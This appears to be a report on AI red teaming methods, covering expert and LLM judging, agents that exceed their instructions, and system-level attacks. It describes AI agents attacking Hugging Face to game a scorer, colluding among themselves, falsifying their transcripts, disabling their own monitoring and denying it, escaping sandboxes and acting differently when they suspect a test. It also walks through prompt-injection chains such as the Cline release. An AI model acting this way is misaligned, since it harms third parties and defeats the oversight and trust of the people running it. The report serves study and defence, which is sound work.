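Testers need subject knowledge to recognise a bad answer. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* found that GPT-4 wrongly implied that people with felonies in Nevada must go through a process to regain their voting rights. The answer would sound plausible to anyone who didn't know the state's law. De la Fuente and colleagues asked current and former election officials whether their questions reflected what voters ask. They also wrote complete answers from official sources before scoring anything.

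Experts can also make scenarios more varied. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts at three levels of clinical severity and three levels of directness, with psychiatrists supervising the severity levels. Varying both matters because a person at serious risk may only hint at it.

People from the affected groups will think of questions that others miss. The Center for Democracy & Technology tested five chatbots on voting with a disability, including questions about curbside voting. A general set of election questions might not have covered these topics. A quarter of the chatbots' answers could have dissuaded or prevented someone from voting.

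Models can also answer less reliably in Spanish than in English. De la Fuente and colleagues rated 71% of English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish answers. In IFPG's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the safety behaviour of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models carried over surprisingly well to Spanish, Dutch and Chinese. These results don't conflict, because a model can refuse dangerous requests in Spanish but still get facts wrong, such as Arizona's voter registration deadline.

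Testing a model in other languages takes more than translating the English prompts. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report a joint test by government AI institutes in ten languages, and recommend adapting each prompt to the culture as well as the language. In Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi, for example, the models avoided blunt refusals, which would be impolite, so a tester who expected a plain "no" could misread their answers.

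De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question only once per model and language, so they treat the differences between models as only indicative. Asking each question many times, as Microsoft did with its image prompts, would show whether a wrong deadline was a rare error or the model's usual answer.

This work can mean reading disturbing material for days, so Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to have mental health support and be able to step away when they need to.

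### How far experts agree on severity

Someone has to judge how harmful each answer is, and experts can disagree widely. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists use the same instructions to rate 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. Their agreement scores were between 0.087 and 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.4. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

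In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk. Their agreement was much better, at 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies used different statistics, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore.

One likely reason is that Bentley and colleagues gave their clinicians a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked a direct question about safety. Those are easier to agree on than the general quality of a reply. The clinicians also all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company behind the scoring system, and had trained together on it. Their agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but not that the rules are right. When they did disagree, it was most often between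 "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale.

When experts disagree about how serious a problem is, a red team that averages their ratings may report the problem as mild even though none of them rated it that way. It would do better to report the disagreement and the reasons for it.

### AI judges

A few experts can't read thousands of answers, so testers often use a language model as the judge. In Bentley and colleagues' study, the main AI judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81. But the four AI judges tested missed about 15% to 23% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm.

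*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) found that AI judges could be too generous. The study cut off half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models recognised that information was missing. On a sample of 50 replies, the AI judges approved 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, so the size of the gap depends on which clinician is right. The sample was also small, and many of the shortened messages were still answerable.

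Afrasyab's judges also tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked most careful. A red team can avoid that problem by choosing a judge from a different developer. Adding more judges is less certain to help. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested replies to users with symptoms of psychosis and found that a single judge did slightly better than a panel.

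*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) separates an LLM judge's ability to rank replies from its leniency. A judge that scores everything too high may still be good enough to choose between two models, but it would be a poor way to decide whether either is safe enough to release.

AI judges are more dependable on simpler questions. De la Fuente and colleagues used one to decide whether a model had refuted a false claim, and estimated its accuracy at 92% to 100%. They checked only about 30 of those answers (5%) by hand, too few to rule out an error rate of several percent. Vij and colleagues consider AI judges promising as a first pass but want people to review subtle cases. Some replies in their tests began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions.

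For the email assistant, an AI judge could reasonably check whether each draft states the correct return period. People should read a random sample of the drafts it approves, not only the ones it rejects, because any errors it missed will be in the approved drafts.

### Compared with a search engine, a form or a clerk

None of these error rates measures marginal risk, the risk a component adds compared with what people would otherwise use, because the tests didn't put the same questions to a baseline. In IFPG's October sample, 5.9% of chatbot answers could mislead a voter. If 4% of answers from an ordinary web search could also mislead, the chatbot adds 19 misleading answers per 1,000, not 59. If the figure for search is 8%, the chatbot reduces the risk.

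Evidence on how chatbots compare with search engines is limited. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes an experiment in which people who researched political issues learned as much from a chatbot as from Google Search. It also cites research suggesting that people may gain shallower knowledge from AI summaries. But the experiment used models that are now old, and it tested learning about topics such as climate policy, which is a different task from finding a registration deadline. Two of the seven products in IFPG's test are part of Google Search, so a search baseline without AI would have to leave out Google's AI answers.

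An official website or form is a stricter baseline for voting rules. The States United Democracy Center (2026) calls states' election websites the best source, and found that AI platforms directed voters to them less than half the time. A form can't answer follow-up questions, but it doesn't generate false deadlines. A clerk can answer questions and ask which county the voter lives in, but may be hard to reach and is sometimes wrong. A fair comparison would use the same questions and scoring rules for the AI component, the official website or form, and the clerk.

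Someone in distress at three in the morning may have a helpline or a friend to turn to instead of an AI component, or may have nobody. Jafari and colleagues point out that an outright refusal can do harm in a crisis if it fails to connect the person with help. A test that counts every refusal as safe would miss this harm.

The shop has an easier job because it can take a few hundred old customer emails, compare its staff's replies with the assistant's drafts, and count the mistakes in both. It might find that employees also misquote the return policy.

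### Whether this counts as red teaming

A security specialist could object that most of this isn't red teaming. Sinha and colleagues define red teaming by its imitation of an adversary, and a voter asking about a deadline isn't an adversary. Checking answers against a prepared list of facts looks more like ordinary quality testing or benchmarking.

The objection is largely right about the voting tests. Both used fixed questions and scored the answers, which is close to what Bullwinkel and colleagues call benchmarking. But it is less convincing for the conversations with a distressed user. In those, the testers had to imagine how a particular person might come to harm, respond to what the chatbot said, and look for failures that nobody had listed yet. They needed the same skills as someone imitating an attacker, even though the user they imitated meant no harm.

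*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests using red teaming to find failures that could happen in the real world, and field testing to measure how common they are in regular use. NPR's hurried voter is an example of red teaming, and Anthropic's count of requests for voting advice is a small step towards field testing. A company needs both kinds of evidence, but what it calls the work can affect whom it hires. For example, a security firm may be very good at stealing the shop's customer list but have nobody who would notice that the return period is wrong.

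## Agents that exceed their instructions without an attacker

Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to send a supplier next month's delivery date. The date is in a planning file that the assistant isn't allowed to open. The assistant finds a manager's password in an old message, logs in as the manager, reads the date and sends it. The supplier gets the correct date, but neither the employee nor any outsider asked the assistant to find and use the manager's password.

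This category covers harmful or unauthorised actions that an AI component takes on its own while pursuing a legitimate task. It largely matches what NIST, NSA and CISA call a control incident. The component adds all of this risk to an email program that had no AI before, because ordinary code that can't open a file returns an error and stops. It adds less risk when compared with a human assistant, who might also borrow a colleague's password to finish a task.

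### Bugs, hijacked agents and careless instructions

The assistant could also have read the planning file for other reasons. If the software lacked a permission check, the cause was an ordinary bug. If a stranger's email contained an instruction to look for passwords, the stranger hijacked the assistant. If the employee wrote "get into that file however you can", the instruction was careless. A case belongs in this category if the controls worked, nobody suggested a way around them, and a sensible employee would have accepted the refusal.

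In real cases, it can be harder to tell whether an agent exceeded its instructions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests of hacking ability in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An agent with no reason to doubt that its target is simulated is doing what the testers asked when it attacks, and the fault lies mostly in the setup. But if the agent notes signs that the target is real and continues, it has exceeded its instructions. Testers may need to read the agent's reasoning to tell these cases apart.

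Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests.

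Cases caused by careless instructions can be the hardest to distinguish from cases in which an agent exceeds its instructions. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A vague instruction could explain why the agent weakened the monitoring, but not why it denied doing so.

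Companies sometimes describe such incidents as ordinary errors. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes and on tasks that were too difficult or impossible. Those mistakes gave the agents the opportunity, but what the agents did with it wasn't a bug in the usual sense. A company that deploys agents widely will also make small mistakes again.

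### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran the evaluation without the safeguards it uses in its products. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT‑5.6 Sol.

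METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

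Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident on 21 July. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

There had been earlier signs. In May, an agent in training couldn't reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents to share it. Later that month, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After an outage in early July, OpenAI paused its cyber evaluations, made repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The company acknowledges that some of these signals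 could have led to an earlier response.

### What the agents were trying to do

The developers estimated that 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve with the method the instructions required. Agents given these tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

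| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of them, the main motive was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. It also considers the two main motives hard to separate, since an agent might want old records to learn how the scorer worked.

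The agents had already worked out the answers they needed to submit, but wrongly expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and declined to take part. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using credentials it had no right to. Such restraint was the exception, and over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined in. Recognising a boundary is therefore poor evidence that a model will respect it.

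Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, so they were not only pursuing their own scores. The 25 agents with assignments are also hard to classify, because text from elsewhere had redirected them, much as a hidden instruction redirects a hijacked agent. But that text came from other agents that had exceeded their instructions, and no outsider was directing the group. The incident as a whole therefore belongs in this category, even if some individual agents behaved like hijacked ones.

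### Where the comparison with insiders fails

Sinha and colleagues' comparison to insider threats is useful for choosing safeguards. Companies limit what each employee can access and monitor for unusual use. The same measures would help with the email assistant that finds a manager's password.

The parallel with a dishonest employee is weaker on motive. Investigators of such an employee might look for debts, a grudge or a payment from a competitor, but the Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test. Dismissal and prosecution deter many employees but have no obvious equivalent for an agent.

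A company's 700 employees are very unlikely to all attack the same target on the same weekend, but 700 copies of one model might, because they share its flaws. For the same reason, replacing one agent with another copy achieves nothing. However, agents often write out their reasoning, which gives investigators evidence that they rarely have about a person.

That advantage may be shrinking. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI evaluated its newer model, Astra, and found that the model's written reasoning can reveal substantially less about misbehaviour.

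### Revising the judgement of 2025

The Hugging Face attack began in an artificial test but compromised a real company. Sinha and colleagues' judgement in September 2025 that such agents posed very little risk is therefore out of date. They had noted that some systems showed misalignment only in artificial scenarios, and that the concern might grow as agents became more capable and interacted more with the real world.

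Another case occurred in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". METR's findings on motive cover only the Hugging Face attack, not this breach.

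Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. These cases are useful evidence, but their number depends partly on what the company chooses to publish. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes agents that took over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and reportedly made over 15,000 edits. OpenAI hadn't disclosed this incident because it considered the case similar to ones it had already shared. After outside researchers documented it, the company called for standards on when to disclose such incidents.

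This doesn't mean that an ordinary office assistant is likely to attack another company. OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. The agents were also working on hacking tasks, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. But an office assistant will often receive a task that it can't complete with the access it has.

Evidence from more normal use suggests a low rate. In September 2026, Anthropic reported certain kinds of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. The misbehaviour was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. At that limit, an email assistant producing a million outputs a year could still misbehave up to 100 times. Anthropic also raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the year's incidents. That summarises the change reasonably,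 but a company buying an agent should care more about what its own copy can access.

### Tests with obstacles and temptations

A red team can test for this risk by giving an agent a realistic task in a sandbox and adding an obstacle, such as a file it has no permission to open, or an opportunity to exceed its instructions, such as a password left where it will find it. The task contains no hostile text. The team counts how often the agent takes an unauthorised action, and how often it stops, asks for help or finishes the task properly.

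Anthropic ran tests of this general kind on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported a lower tendency to leave the sandbox. Help Net Security gave the rates in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026):

| Model | Scenarios in which it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox |
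| --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% is large, but the difference between the two newer models is too small to mean much. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, so these figures measure what a model does when it has an opportunity, not how often it would escape from a well-built sandbox or misbehave in an office. Still, if each opportunity carried an independent 3.1% chance, the model would have an even chance of taking at least one within 22 opportunities.

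The tests can themselves be dangerous. The Hugging Face attack, the four Claude incidents and the UK institute's nine runs all happened during evaluations. The makers of the email assistant should use invented messages and worthless credentials. They should also check for themselves that the sandbox has no connection to real systems, because telling the agent that it has no internet access does not protect those systems.

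### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in deployment, so the test may underestimate how often it misbehaves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which means that dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

The effect on a test result depends on how often the model suspects a test and how much this changes its behaviour:

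observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a is its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and b is its rate when it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 1% and b is 10%. If the model suspects a test in 90% of test scenarios, the red team will see it misbehave in 1.9% of them. If it suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 9.1% of those.

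A model that suspects a test can also be more willing to do damage, because it may treat its surroundings as a simulation and the damage as unreal. Testers therefore can't correct for suspicion by adjusting every observed rate of harmful behavior upward.

Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company also looked for suspicion in the model's internal workings. A judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the suspicion was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports these figures. Its main criticism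 is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

The complaint is valid because s alone isn't enough to correct the observed rate, and even s is hard to measure. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation. This doesn't conflict with the 43% figure, because considering a possibility is a much weaker condition than acting on it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

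The improvement from 39% to 3.1% could therefore come from better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. More realistic scenarios would help, but a model can learn to recognise those too, so testers also need evidence from real use.

### Reading the records afterwards

Records of real work show what agents did outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents and leaves out evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR believes most of the cases happened in real use. Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with its models) are the source of 21 cases, and an OpenAI post is the source of the other three. The split probably reflects which companies publish details more than whose agents are worse.

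Large reviews can miss incidents. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. The search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access, and those contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is reassuring about unauthorised internet use, but a scan for web addresses wouldn't find an email assistant that misused a password inside the company.

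Agents' transcripts may also be wrong. METR found false entries about the agents' own actions in at least 7% of the Hugging Face transcripts. All the false entries it noticed were small experiments, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Reviewers are safer if they can compare a transcript with logs the agent can't change.

Nobody could have read all those transcripts in six days, so METR relied heavily on GPT‑5.6 Sol to review them, the same model that some of the attacking agents used. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent under review. One of its summaries didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious code change. METR saw no specific sign that its AI reviewers were lying, but doubts it would have noticed if they had been.

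*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep certain information and give it to investigators on request. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones to learn what the agent's motives were and how training and deployment produced them. Ideally, outsiders would conduct or at least review the investigations. For the email assistant, a useful log would include the user's request, the agent's tool calls and any refusals by the permission system. Cases where the agent is refused and then succeeds by another route deserve a closer look.

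### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators usually see a model only briefly before its release. METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Mythos 5.2 through an API, with some information from Anthropic. METR received no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Such an evaluation can measure what a model can do, but it won't show how thousands of copies have behaved inside the company over the previous three months.

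Longer access led the investigators in the Hugging Face case to substantially revise their findings. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They returned twice and eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, when it was part of an agent's name.

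Arrangements in autumn 2026 went further. In September, Anthropic agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of its four incidents. The agreement gave METR wide access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information with it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

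OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Evaluators who stay for months can see agents doing ordinary work, which reduces the problem of models recognising tests. They can also ask for records that a company wouldn't think to offer. But they depend on the companies' consent, whereas bank examiners have legal powers. METR writes that it knew, while investigating OpenAI, that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

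## Testing the system as a whole

A red team could test each of the five categories of risk separately, find nothing serious, and still miss a way to steal the company's files. The email assistant has seven parts, which make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Some failures occur only when two or three parts interact, and a team that works through one category at a time will try few of these combinations.

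Wang and colleagues give an example of safe actions that become harmful together. An agent may do no harm by creating a sensitive image and saving it on the user's computer, and its email tool may have many harmless uses. But emailing that image to certain people would be harmful, and testing either tool alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can also build a secure system from insecure components if they add proper controls. Suppose the model in the email assistant often obeys hidden instructions, but ordinary code blocks the assistant from opening the price list. Testing the model alone would reveal a serious weakness, yet a hidden instruction couldn't make the assistant open and send that file.

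### Microsoft's attack in stages

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation that combined several weaknesses in one application. The testers first used prompt injection to learn which internal functions the application had. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the application write a script that called those functions. When they ran the script, it sent out private user data.

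Each stage might look minor if reported separately. A list of function names usually isn't very sensitive, a script does nothing until something runs it, and many applications run code as a normal feature. The harm came from carrying out these stages in sequence. One success shows that this was possible, but not how often it would work.

### How a problem report led to an unauthorised release

Cline is an AI coding assistant whose developers keep its code on GitHub. In December 2025, they set up an AI agent to sort the problem reports people file there. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands while processing it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that an outsider could therefore use prompt injection to run commands too.

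The developers had limited the agent's permissions, so it couldn't change Cline's code. But it shared temporary storage with a separate process that published new versions of the software and had access to the publishing credentials. An attacker could use the shared storage to get from the agent to the publishing process.

A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the problem on 1 January 2026. The developers did nothing about it until Khan made it public on 9 February. They then removed the agent within 30 minutes. They also tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but for one publishing service they deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the credential that still worked to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. That version was available for about eight hours.

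The damage was small because the tool itself was unchanged and OpenClaw wasn't malicious. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. But the same credential could have been used to publish malware.

A review of the agent's permissions might have found them acceptable, since the agent couldn't change the code. A review of the publishing process might also have found no problem, because that process didn't read messages from strangers. The agent wasn't part of the product that customers installed, so a red team that tested only the product would have missed it. Staff made the last mistake, an ordinary human error, when they checked a web page that showed no active credentials instead of testing whether the old credential still worked.

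Cline points out that none of the individual techniques was new, only the combination.

### Working back from losses

Testers can't try every combination, so they need a way to choose which ones to test. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses that a system must prevent and works back to the events that could cause them. A version called STPA-Sec covers deliberate attacks. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026), a paper for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, applies STPA-Sec to a drone swarm.

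The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses, and the hazards (dangerous situations) that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows which parts give commands to which others and what information comes back.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would create a hazard. A missing command can also be unsafe.
4. Work out which attacks or accidents could cause each unsafe action, and choose defences, preferably ones that work against several.

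The same steps would work for the email assistant:

| | Drone swarm | Email assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | The base is left undefended | Confidential information gets out |
| Hazard | The system doesn't detect an intruder | The assistant releases a file to someone with no right to it |
| Unsafe control action | A drone raises no alert when an unidentified person is present | The assistant sends the price list to an outsider |
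| Possible cause | Something draws the drone away from its route | A hidden instruction, or a vague request from an employee |

STPA-Sec treats attacks and accidents together because the same design flaws can cause both, and a single fix may prevent both.

### The drone wargame

In the wargame, a swarm of drones guards the perimeter of a base. One person supervises the swarm through an AI agent, and a vision model looks for intruders. The defending team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. The attacking team had incomplete knowledge of the system, so it worked out what any such system must do, such as plan a route, avoid obstacles and remember what to report. It identified five responsibilities this way, and all five were in the defenders' design.

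Both teams listed the same four losses, but the defenders ranked loss of life first and the attackers ranked loss of sensitive information first. The defenders also missed a hazard that the attackers found, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

Three of the planned attacks had the same aim, to stop a drone from raising an alert about an intruder:

- **Intruders disguise themselves as friendly forces.** This failed, because the defenders had planned a system of identification tags.
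- **Intruders wear patterns designed to confuse the vision model.** The defenders had considered countermeasures, but the outcome depended on a practical test.
- **A decoy draws the drone away.** This succeeded. The drone automatically leaves its route to investigate anything ambiguous, and the defenders had no countermeasure.

The decoy shows how parts that are safe on their own can fail together. The vision model behaves correctly when it reports that something is unclear, and so does the drone when it goes to look. Testing them separately might reveal nothing wrong.

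The attackers came up with 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the system. The defenders hadn't anticipated 11 of the 21. Three succeeded and seven partly succeeded.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate attacks and directs attackers' attention to the whole system. The range of attacks, which included jamming radio signals and overwhelming the operator with alerts, supports the claim about attackers. The evidence that STPA-Sec helps defenders is weaker. They anticipated 10 attacks, but no other team tried the same task without STPA-Sec, so it is unclear how many they would have anticipated without it.

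### The argument for a single profession

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming should develop as a branch of cyber red teaming. The argument has four main premises.

**Attackers take the easiest path.** Someone who wants to steal a company's price list will exploit a flaw in either the model or the mail server, so a red team that may attack only one of them imitates a real attacker poorly. This argument for testing the whole system is convincing for theft and sabotage, but it has little bearing on failures that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot giving a voter the wrong deadline.

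Sinha and colleagues expect most vulnerabilities in complex AI systems to come from the way the model and the surrounding software depend on each other, and the Cline case supports this. But it only follows that people who understand models and people who understand networks should test together. They could do that on the same project while belonging to separate professions.

**Cyber red teams already have mature procedures for agreeing on rules, modeling threats and disclosing flaws.** They also have toolkits such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which each bundle many tools. AI red-teaming tools are largely research code that is often not regularly maintained. CSET likewise calls cyber red teaming "relatively mature and well-understood" and the definition of AI red teaming "fuzzier".

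The AI field lacks good coordination in disclosing vulnerabilities. For example, researchers found a way to extract training data from a model and told OpenAI, which fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

Cyber red teaming has adapted to new technologies before, including the internet, cloud services and connected household and industrial devices. This is the weakest premise, because those technologies changed where software ran and what it connected to, but people still wrote its rules. A model learns its rules from data, so past success with written code is only modest evidence that cyber red teams will adapt to AI models too.

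Spring and Bawa add that organisations save time and money if they don't set up a parallel testing process for AI. Their agency, CISA, already includes AI systems in its red teaming.

### What 168 papers can show

The main evidence that the two fields work separately is the review mentioned earlier. All 99 AI papers in it reported attacking an AI component, and none reported attacking ordinary software. None of the 69 cyber papers reported attacking an AI component.

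Such a clean split is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 69 cyber papers were a random sample of all cyber papers, the share of all cyber papers that attack AI components would be unlikely to exceed about 4%. The equivalent limit for AI papers that attack ordinary software is 3%.

The larger problem is that papers are a poor record of what testers do. Researchers publish what is new, so they rarely describe planning meetings or routine scans. Companies also keep much of their work private. Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the company's existing red teams and became official in 2018. In 2021 it worked mainly on application security, and it still tests for ordinary flaws as well as harmful content. Bullwinkel and colleagues say other organisations' approaches vary widely, with some including penetration testing and others testing only the generative AI features.

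Interviews can give a better picture of practice. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. More than half had under a year of experience, which fits the view that the field is young. But the researchers excluded people whose work didn't concern harm to users, including two who tested AI in textile manufacturing, so the interviews can't show how many AI red teams also attack ordinary software.

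The review is good evidence of a gap in published research. It is weaker evidence that companies have the same gap.

### The argument for separate institutions

Opponents of a merger argue that AI flaws differ in kind from software flaws. A programmer can fix a missing permission check, but many weaknesses in models have no complete fix. Finding them can also take different talents. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance recommends artists and writers as testers because they are good with language. It calls retrofitting existing security teams for this work "inadequate and potentially dangerous".

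Spring and Bawa reply that ordinary software is unpredictable too. They cite Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that implies no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem doesn't fully support their reply, because engineers can still prove useful facts about particular programs, which they can't yet do for large models.

Existing channels for reporting security flaws also leave out much of what goes wrong with AI. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 36% had no channel for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and only 18% had a policy that mentioned AI flaws. Where policies addressed AI, the kinds of flaw they accepted varied greatly:

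| Kind of flaw | Share in scope |
| --- | --- |
| Model extraction | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

Policies mostly accept flaws that resemble a traditional break-in, but when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents, they found that most of the incidents concerned content safety. If AI reports go through the usual security channels, many companies will reject the kind of problem that the public reports most often.

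The law can also make AI flaws harder to report. A researcher who finds an ordinary flaw can normally attach evidence, but if a model produces sexual images of children, the evidence itself may be illegal to keep or send. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only one gave guidance on such material.

The same flaw can also affect many developers' models. A researcher who wants to warn them all may have to complete a different form for each, and the forms in the comparison had between 7 and 53 fields. For such reasons, some researchers want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bounty programmes with their own rules for paying people who find them. They worry that cybersecurity practices would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field.

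Sinha and colleagues answer that AI and ordinary software have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, even if the systems themselves differ in kind. Piao and colleagues likewise say that a command that leaks sensitive data has exploited a vulnerability, whether it worked through a database or a language model.

This answer works for leaks and unauthorised actions, but not for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a grieving user, because nobody has broken into the system.

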